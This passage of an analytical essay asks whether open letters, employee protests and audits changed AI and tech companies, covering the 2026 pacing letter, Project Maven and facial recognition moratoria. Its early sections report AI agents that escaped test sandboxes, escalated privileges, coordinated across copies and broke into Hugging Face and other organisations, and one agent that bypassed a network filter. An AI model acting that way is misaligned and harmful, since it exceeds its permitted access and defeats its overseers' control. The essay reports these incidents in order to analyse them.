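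No frontier developer gave up the goal as a result. The signatories included scientists, bishops' advisers, actors and soldiers, but the press release named no head of a frontier company, and a company could ignore all the signatories without losing an employee or a customer. The range of signatories may matter more to politicians, who have to consider the views of 64 percent of Americans.

### The Hugging Face break-in

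The next letter came from inside the companies, shortly after an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. It had trained the stronger model to refuse fewer requests. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used a previously unknown flaw in network software, gained extra privileges until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because it might have the solutions.

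METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 copies of the models, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Unlike OpenAI, METR thought the agents acted mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal answers.

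Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the incident changed the minds of people whom open letters had not persuaded. Amodei gave it as one of two reasons for wanting slower progress; the other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures that November. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argued that the attack had unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, though without the aim of taking over, and that developers should probably slow down now.

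### Asking Washington for brakes

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The employees argue that AI may soon do most AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

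Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave the number of signatories on the first day, and by 19 September *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. An early tally, quoted by the AI blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn:

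| Company | Signatures, 28 July | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These employees asked a government for tools, rather than asking their own employers to stop, because they argued that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone. A request to one company would therefore run into the same problem as the pause letter. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and by November lawyers were publishing advice on the problem, including *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

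The modest wording also brought in people who disagreed about whether to slow down at all. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction to a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped laboratories would voluntarily start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

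For the same reason, endorsing the statement committed the companies to very little. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within about a day. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which did not require it to do anything that week. Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for much stronger measures, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" a danger that many of them privately consider enormous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, had made a similar complaint in TIME about the pause letter, which he refused to sign because it asked for too little.

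### The letter for open models

Four days before the employees' statement, a group of companies had argued against restricting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Microsoft organised their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon, and that OpenAI joined later.

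The companies argued that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed. Attackers can breach them, and the models can fail in ways that outsiders never see. If a few providers control all the advanced models, each provider becomes a single point of failure, whereas a public model lets many researchers find and fix its weaknesses. The companies also defended distillation, training one model on the output of another, as an ordinary and legitimate technique. Many of them also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when more people can run one.

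Anthropic did not sign. It replied three days later that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but warned of cyber and biological attacks and wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

Willison reads the open-weights letter as an attempt to head off US restrictions. It was not a reply to the employees' letter, and OpenAI supported both. The two are still in tension, because a government that wants to slow the development of the most capable models has to be able to hold a model back, and nobody can recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

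### From July to December

Unlike in 2023, some companies did then stop or delay work:

- 11 to 13 July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, which discloses the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concludes on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).
- 28 July: The employees publish their statement.
- 30 July: Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
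- 18 August: OpenAI announces that it has paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it dates the restart of its largest planned run to 28 August.
- 31 August: Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reports that it has halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
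- 12 September: Amodei publishes his essay, which proposes outside evaluators inside every laboratory, then coordination among companies in democracies, then among governments worldwide.
- 20 to 25 September: An OpenAI agent gets around a network filter during training and queries an outside chatbot. OpenAI stops that run and then pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
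- 28 September: Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reports that OpenAI will not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned.
- 30 November: Amodei announces that Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first stage of building it, from November to January.

### What stopped the training runs

Although the break-in and the employees' statement came close together, the statement can hardly have caused OpenAI's August pause. Writing the day after the statement, thezvi noted that Altman had already described on a podcast a partial halt to deal with the misbehaviour. OpenAI was also worried about Astra, its next model. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level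 of hacking ability in its safety policy, and that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The break-in and these findings are enough to explain the pause.

In August, a month after admitting its own break-ins, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests, the kind of work in which its models had escaped, and the training environments it considered riskiest. These choices suggest that it was fixing a known fault rather than responding to the employees, who were worried about AI speeding up AI research. If it had been responding to them, it would probably have slowed that research instead.

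The September pause has an even more specific trigger, although accounts of it differ. The Press Trust of India tied it to the agent that got past the filter on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both are security failures. Amodei's essay probably did not make a pause necessary, but it was only two weeks old and Altman had publicly agreed with it, so it may have made a broad pause easier to announce.

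GPT-6.1 Astra failed internal tests. It did not reliably stay within the limits its testers had set, and a company has good commercial reasons not to sell such a model. The decision was a third-level change, a release decision, and affected only that version. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by 26 November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

Anthropic's delay is the change most likely to have resulted from public argument. It changed a training programme, the fourth and highest level, and Amodei denied that any incident had caused it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him saying the company acted "proactively" to hold itself to a higher standard. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving over 100 more, and would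 delay again if its safeguards were not good enough in January. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

Amodei signed the employees' statement, used its phrase as his title and linked to it in September. But he gave the break-in and the speed of AI progress as his reasons, and he might have reached the same view without the statement. Nearly a tenth of his staff had signed, and they could have influenced him, or he them. His explanation also makes the company look good, and outsiders never saw the original timetable, so they can't tell how much of the six-week delay came from caution and how much from the usual lateness of large projects.

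Comparing companies doesn't show whether the letters slowed development. OpenAI and Anthropic, which paused, had the most signatures of the three companies in the tally, but they were also the two that had disclosed break-ins by their own models. Meta further complicates the comparison, since Mark Zuckerberg said in September that it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). With so few companies, nobody can separate the effect of the signatures from the effect of the break-ins.

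The effect of government pressure is even harder to measure. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, had begun investigating the laboratories before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so lawyers at both companies may have urged caution in August. The president was pushing in the opposite direction. TVW describes executive orders to limit state regulation and a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, and the White House accord that companies signed in September was also voluntary. None of this government pressure seems strong enough to have stopped a training run.

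The employees' statement may have mattered mostly by making it respectable to talk about slowing down. Reiner's idea of "cover" for cautious companies fits 2026 better than 2023. On the day the statement came out, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and other company leaders backed Amodei's essay within two days (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In November OpenAI published figures on how its pretraining had improved over time and proposed them as a measure for pacing. So far these are only statements and proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) continued to reject a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

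### Who gains from a delay

Amodei fears that authoritarian states would gain ground if American laboratories slowed down, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate how much. It puts Chinese laboratories six or seven months behind American ones, and 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, methods and leaks. If American laboratories held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. The estimate depends heavily on how much Chinese progress comes from learning from American work, which is difficult to observe from outside.

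Domestic rivals are a more immediate problem for a company that slows down alone. In the month Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining, OpenAI released its two new models and Google's Gemini Neon won enthusiastic reviews. Amodei has asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait of its own, but this does not bind its competitors.

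## When do technology companies give way to their own employees?

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government for something OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to endorse. Employees find it harder to make their own company turn away a customer. The best-known success came at Google in 2018, over a Pentagon programme called Project Maven.

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI to identify and track objects in military drone footage. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company tried to conceal the deal by working through a contractor, ECS Federal. Executives played down the contract as worth $9 million, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

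The news came out in March 2018, and in April about 3,000 employees signed an open letter asking Google to cancel Maven and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They argued partly on commercial grounds, warning that Maven would damage Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent" (letter reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). They also rejected the excuse that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too, writing that Google was different because of its history and its "direct reach into the lives of billions of users" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). In May the philosopher Peter Asaro and other academics publicly backed them.

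On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". By then more than 4,000 people had signed and at least a dozen had resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 7 June Google published a set of AI principles.

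The employees had won a decision about a product (the third level of change) and a written policy (the second), but less than they had asked for. Google would finish the contract instead of cancelling it. In its principles, Google ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage might still have been allowed under the rule on weapons, since its immediate purpose is to find things. The company also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

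The evidence that the protest caused the withdrawal is strong. Fox Business' *Google won't renew controversial drone project with Pentagon amid employee backlash* relays an account of the meeting in which Greene gave the backlash as the reason. Her division was seeking a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, JEDI, so she had little to gain from telling the military's other suppliers that her own engineers could stop a deal. Google's withdrawal from the JEDI bidding that October is weaker evidence, because the company said both that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

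### How the pledge ended

Maven continued without Google, so the protest changed who did the work and perhaps delayed it. The US military now uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to help identify potential targets, as IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* describes.

Google also sought work from the Pentagon again well before it dropped its pledge. In a later letter to the company, the Office of Senator Markey cited a *Wired* article from November 2021 about its renewed efforts to work with the military. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for the cloud programme that replaced JEDI.

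On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance that it had made in June 2018. Fortune (2025) noted that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. *Responsible AI*, Google's blog post announcing the new principles, did not mention the deleted promises. It cited a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead and that companies should support national security. That July the Pentagon picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as AI suppliers (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

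Employees tried again in 2026. The Pentagon had dropped Anthropic in February for refusing to let it use Claude without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI had signed a deal for classified work soon afterwards. On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, many of them from DeepMind, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. In their letter, quoted in News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, they argued that harmful uses could otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’*.

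The next day, news broke that Google had signed. Under the terms reported in Business Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google cannot veto the government's lawful decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

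Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, left in June. NDTV's *'Ashamed To Work'* quotes his claim that senior managers "had insisted that Google wouldn't sign" and had largely ignored his warnings. A director resigned over the contracts the same month, and *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) gives the director's verdict in its title. The researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October, but Google kept the contract.

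The timing of resignations may matter. In 2018, employees resigned while Google was still deciding whether to renew a contract, so it could satisfy the protesters by letting the contract expire. In 2026, the best-known resignations came after Google had signed an agreement, and it would have had to break that agreement to win anyone back. Employees who leave at that point also can no longer vote or argue inside the company.

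### Where employees' power comes from

Belfield tried to explain the employees' victories of 2018 soon afterwards. He treats a protest as a bargain in which each side's power depends on how much it can harm the other if they fail to agree. He found four conditions that favoured AI researchers: they were scarce, their products needed constant upkeep, their employers depended on the goodwill of consumers, and they belonged to a close professional community. All four conditions have changed since then, some more than others.

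Technology companies can give way when the employees they need are scarce. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power". OpenAI's staff demonstrated this in November 2023, when nearly every employee signed a letter demanding Sam Altman's return after the board fired him. According to Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024), the letter "did get results". Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so the board could have lost the whole workforce within days.

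Most engineers are in a weaker position. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 44 people who organise technology workers in the United States, describes mass layoffs, including of engineers, and growing retaliation. Foreign employees on H-1B visas also risk losing their right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. Because the interviewees were organisers, some of them recruited through an activist network, the study probably overrepresents people who have clashed with an employer.

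AI may further weaken engineers' bargaining power by doing their work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, by its own count, Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, but the figure suggests that a company could now replace some of the engineers who walk out more easily than it could in 2018. The few researchers who can design a frontier model are harder to replace, but such researchers were among those who signed and resigned at DeepMind in 2026, and Google did not give way to them either.

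Belfield reasoned that managers could not sit out a dispute for long because online products need continuous maintenance. None of the protests against military work tested this, because employees signed letters and resigned but did not stop running anything important. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes how Liguori stopped work the day after the April deal by combining sick leave with holiday, but one engineer's absence does Google very little harm.

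It probably matters more that the military can now buy finished, general-purpose AI products. Maven required Google to apply its technology to a particular military task, and engineers can delay that kind of project by refusing to work on it. In 2026 Google said it was giving the Pentagon access to its "commercial models", the ones it sells to everyone. Engineers who improve Gemini for office workers therefore improve it for the army too. Belfield described the government, managers and employees as three parties who could each block military AI. Employees lose much of that veto when the military buys such a product, although the Pentagon may still need some of them to adjust the filters.

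Google still depends on the public more than a defence contractor does, and in 2026 its employees again warned of "irreparable damage" to its reputation. But customers who disliked the deal had fewer alternatives, because OpenAI and xAI had signed similar deals. Giving way to employees had also become riskier, because refusing the deal could anger the government. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, it declared the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of other federal work.

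The 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were nearly 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 then working for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The 600 who signed the 2026 letter were around 0.3 percent of Alphabet's workforce, which had grown to about 190,000 by late 2025. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the later signatories worked at one elite laboratory. But signatures from a large share of a laboratory's staff don't guarantee concessions either. About 200 DeepMind employees, some 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter in May 2024 asking it to end military contracts, and months later they had received no meaningful response, according to البوابة التقنية's *موظفو DeepMind يحتجون على عقود جوجل مع جهات عسكرية* (2024).

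Belfield warned that the community might become less united as it grew, and that people who favoured working with the military might organise better. Employees can still gather many signatures, as *Pacing the Frontier* showed. But many of them now worry most about losing control of AI, whereas Liguori resigned over how the technology was already being used in wars.

Belfield's fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers from the start. Few technology workers belong to unions. Alphabet has had a union since 2021, but it represents a minority of staff and, as Sum and colleagues explain, a minority union cannot negotiate a collective agreement under US law.

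### China, Israel and Unit 8200

Project Dragonfly, Google's secret plan for a censored search engine in China, became public in August 2018, two months after the Maven decision. Employees wrote another open letter. Two of them complained, in an email quoted by Belfield, that protesting against each new project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Vice-President Mike Pence also called on Google to end the project, members of Congress from both parties criticised it, and Google's privacy staff clashed with the project's team. In July 2019 a Google vice-president, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate committee that the company had terminated it. Employees probably helped end the project, but it had so many other opponents that it is impossible to say whether Google would have launched the product without their letter.

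Protests failed to stop Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. After sit-ins at its offices in April 2024, Google dismissed dozens of employees. It kept the contract, which it maintained did not cover weapons, intelligence or other sensitive work. The dismissals made later protests riskier for employees. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were "scared of retaliation", according to IBTimes UK. Google replied that it has safe channels for complaints and strict rules against retaliation.

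Microsoft employees campaigned against the company's Israeli contracts over the same period, also with little success at first. In May 2025 the company said a review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. On 6 August the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported, partly from leaked Microsoft documents, that the Israeli intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The company ordered a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had therefore cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

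The timing suggests that the journalists' reporting prompted Microsoft's decision. More than a year of protest had not produced this result, but seven weeks after the article appeared, Microsoft acted on the specific breach it described. Employees may still deserve some credit, because they kept attention on the subject and because somebody leaked the documents. Microsoft fired several of the protesters, including some who had occupied Smith's office, and kept its other contracts with the ministry. The *Guardian* also reported that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon, so the surveillance may have continued with a different supplier.

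### The right to warn

Employees can only put pressure on a company if they are free to talk about it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the next day. Within a week the company told former employees that it would not take back their shares and released most of them from the promise.

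On 4 June a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had already changed its agreements by then, so the more likely causes of the change are Piper's article and the people behind it, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign when he left and expected to lose his shares. OpenAI also gave up little by dropping the clause, since it said that it had never taken anyone's vested shares.

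*A Right to Warn* asked AI companies not to punish criticism, to create an anonymous way to report risks to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public disclosure if other channels failed. It pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

California has met some of these requests. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers. The protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and it doesn't give them a general right to go to the press. A lawful military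 contract is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk, so such a law would have done little for Liguori, who spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her contract.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | What giving way would cost | Did the company need staff to build something special? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | A $9 million contract, and hopes of more | Yes | Google let it lapse |
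| Dragonfly, 2018–19 | A product not yet on sale | Yes | Google ended it |
| Nimbus, 2024 | A share of $1.2 billion | Less clearly | Google kept it |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Very little | No | OpenAI dropped the clause |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Some services to one unit | Less clearly | Microsoft withdrew them |
| Google's classified work, 2026 | A growing business and the government's goodwill | Only in part | Google signed |

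The successes and failures differ most clearly in how much giving way would cost the company. In all four successes, the company could give way and keep its main business, whereas the Nimbus protesters and the 2026 signatories were asking Google to abandon a whole line of work with an important customer. Cost doesn't fully explain the outcomes, because Google expected Maven to become a large business and China would have been an enormous market.

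The scarcity of skilled workers, Belfield's explanation, accounts for less than one might expect, since they were also scarce at DeepMind in 2026. The need for special engineering fits the cases at Google but not the one at Microsoft. Every protest received press coverage, including those that failed. Coverage seems to have been most effective when reporters had documents showing that a company was doing something it had denied or could not defend, as at OpenAI and Microsoft.

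Six cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters, especially since four come from a single company and all six are famous. Several conditions also changed together between 2018 and 2026: the product became more general, the government became more willing to punish a refusal, and a smaller share of employees signed. Google might have refused the classified contract if just one of these had not changed, but nobody can tell which.

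## Does public criticism change products once a fault has been measured or exposed?

Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200 after reporters obtained internal Microsoft documents. Critics don't need a leak to expose a fault in a product already on sale, because anyone can buy access and test it. If they name the company and publish a number that readers can compare with its rivals', the press has a simple story and the company's engineers have a specific fault to fix. A second test then shows whether they fixed it. Researchers did all of this with facial analysis software in 2017 and 2018.

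### A test and a retest

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that labels a face as male or female. They suspected that the usual test photographs did not reveal its mistakes, because about 80 percent of the people in one standard collection and 86 percent in another had lighter skin. They built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

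In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Overall, the three were right for 88 to 94 percent of faces, but IBM's software got 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women wrong and only 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs from the African parliaments could have explained the gap, so they looked at the South African portraits separately. These were of good quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types, and the software still did worst on darker-skinned women.

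To give the companies time to respond, the researchers sent them the paper on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. Security researchers commonly give software makers a similar warning before publishing a flaw. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, in time for Buolamwini to mention it when she presented the work at a conference. Microsoft took 189 days and Megvii 190.

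Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and also tested Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which *Gender Shades* had named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in 2018? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
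| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

### What the comparison can prove

Amazon and Kairos can't quite serve as a control group for whether naming a company makes it fix its product, because nobody tested them in 2017. Amazon's error rate might have been 31 percent all along, or it might have fallen from, say, 50 percent without any public criticism. The named companies improved, and the other two were worse in 2018, but we don't know whether those two improved less. The comparison also covers only five companies, and Raji and Buolamwini did not pick the last two at random. They chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because its founder had responded publicly to the first study.

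The fact that darker-skinned women gained the most doesn't prove much either. The software already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so any general improvement would have shown up mainly in the other groups.

The evidence for the audit's influence comes more from how the companies behaved. IBM and Microsoft both cited *Gender Shades* when announcing their new versions. A company may want to look responsive, but it had little reason to cite an embarrassing study that had played no part in its decision. All three companies also released updates within about six months of receiving the paper. The audit probably at least led them to make the repairs sooner and directed engineers' attention to the people for whom the software worked worst.

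The repair was also in the companies' interest, because overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, which gave them a better product to sell. The rule of thumb for when a company gives way takes into account the cost of changing, which was low here and may even have been negative. Critics should expect less from a test when fixing the fault it exposes would mean selling less of something.

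Independent retesting mattered because IBM's own imitation of the test gave an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software gave a confidence score above 99 percent. The researchers had kept their collection of portraits private so that companies could not train on it, although *Gender Shades* explained how to build a similar one.

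Both studies measured whether software could guess a person's sex, but people worry more about police using it to identify faces. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on matching one photograph with another. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A company could therefore fix the fault that *Gender Shades* measured and leave a more dangerous one in place. Fixing the fault could also cause other harm. To make its data more diverse, IBM collected faces from photographs on Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

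### Seventeen days in 2020

By 2020 many critics wanted companies to stop selling facial recognition to the police, however accurate it was. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had been campaigning against Amazon's Rekognition software for two years. In a 2018 test by the ACLU, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in arrest photographs. Amazon replied that life would be worse if society outlawed new technology because some people might abuse it. According to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*, Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, was still defending police use in February 2020.

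A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May 2020, and protests spread across the United States. Three companies then changed their policies within four days of one another:

- 8 June: IBM tells Congress that it no longer offers "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software, as Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, reported.
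- 10 June: Amazon suspends police use of Rekognition for a year.
- 11 June: Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, says the company will not sell the technology to US police departments until there is a national law, according to Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*.

The companies' own explanations only partly show why they acted. In its letter, IBM condemned mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* mentions neither the audits nor Floyd. It says only that Amazon hoped a year would give Congress time to write rules. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) noted that the company did not say why it was acting then.

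Campaigners stressed how long the campaign had taken. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* called Buolamwini and Raji's research "instrumental" and also credited years of pressure from investors and civil society. The ACLU (2020) noted that Amazon had taken two years to halt police use.

However, probably none of the three companies would have acted that June without the protests. Amazon had known about the audits for more than a year and kept selling, then stopped 16 days after Floyd's death. Microsoft had already fixed most of the fault that *Gender Shades* found in its software, so accuracy alone can't explain its decision.

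The audits probably help explain why the companies gave up facial recognition in particular. The protests were about police violence in general, and technology companies sell the police many other products, including cloud storage and data analysis. Because of the audits and the ACLU's campaign, facial recognition was the one that journalists and politicians already associated with racial bias. The companies could also give it up easily, since police departments were presumably a small share of their customers.

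### What is left of the moratoria

Amazon extended its moratorium in May 2021 without giving an end date or a reason, as WHDH's *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition* reported. The moratorium still applies, but it is narrower than most people would have understood from the announcement. Under the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updated on 11 May 2026, it covers only the use of the face comparison feature by "police departments" in criminal investigations. Police may use the same feature to look for missing persons.

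This narrowing happened early. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that archived copies of the terms show the words about criminal investigations first appearing on 26 June 2020, 16 days after the announcement. In January 2024 reporters noticed that the FBI had listed Rekognition in an official inventory of its AI projects. The FBI planned to use it to find things like weapons and nudity in images, and the entry did not mention faces. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies. Amazon again referred to police departments and said that nothing in the inventory showed a violation.

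The current terms suggest that the moratorium may not cover federal agencies. They set conditions, such as human review and public disclosure, for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that compares faces in criminal investigations. Those conditions would have little purpose if the moratorium already prevented every such agency from making these comparisons.

A former employee, Charles Forrest, has also claimed in a British employment case that Amazon sold the technology to UK police. Amazon denies breaching its moratorium, and Biometric Update could not verify his documents (*AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*).

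Microsoft's commitment has lasted better. The company says it has prohibited the use of its Azure face recognition services by or for US police departments since June 2020. In 2022, Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that new customers would have to apply for access and that the company was removing software that guesses "sensitive attributes", including the gender feature that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. In 2024, Microsoft barred police anywhere in the world from using its Azure OpenAI service for real-time facial recognition on body or dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

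IBM's promise had sounded the boldest. In 2023 it won a British government contract to provide biometric matching for immigration control, passports and police investigations. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* put the contract's value at £54.7 million. Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, described it as a return to the market. IBM said the work was "consistent with our 2020 commitment", in a statement quoted in WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023). That is defensible if "general purpose" means software that any customer can buy and use as it likes, because the British system is built for one customer. But IBM's letter was about racial profiling, and few readers would have guessed that it allowed work on a police database.

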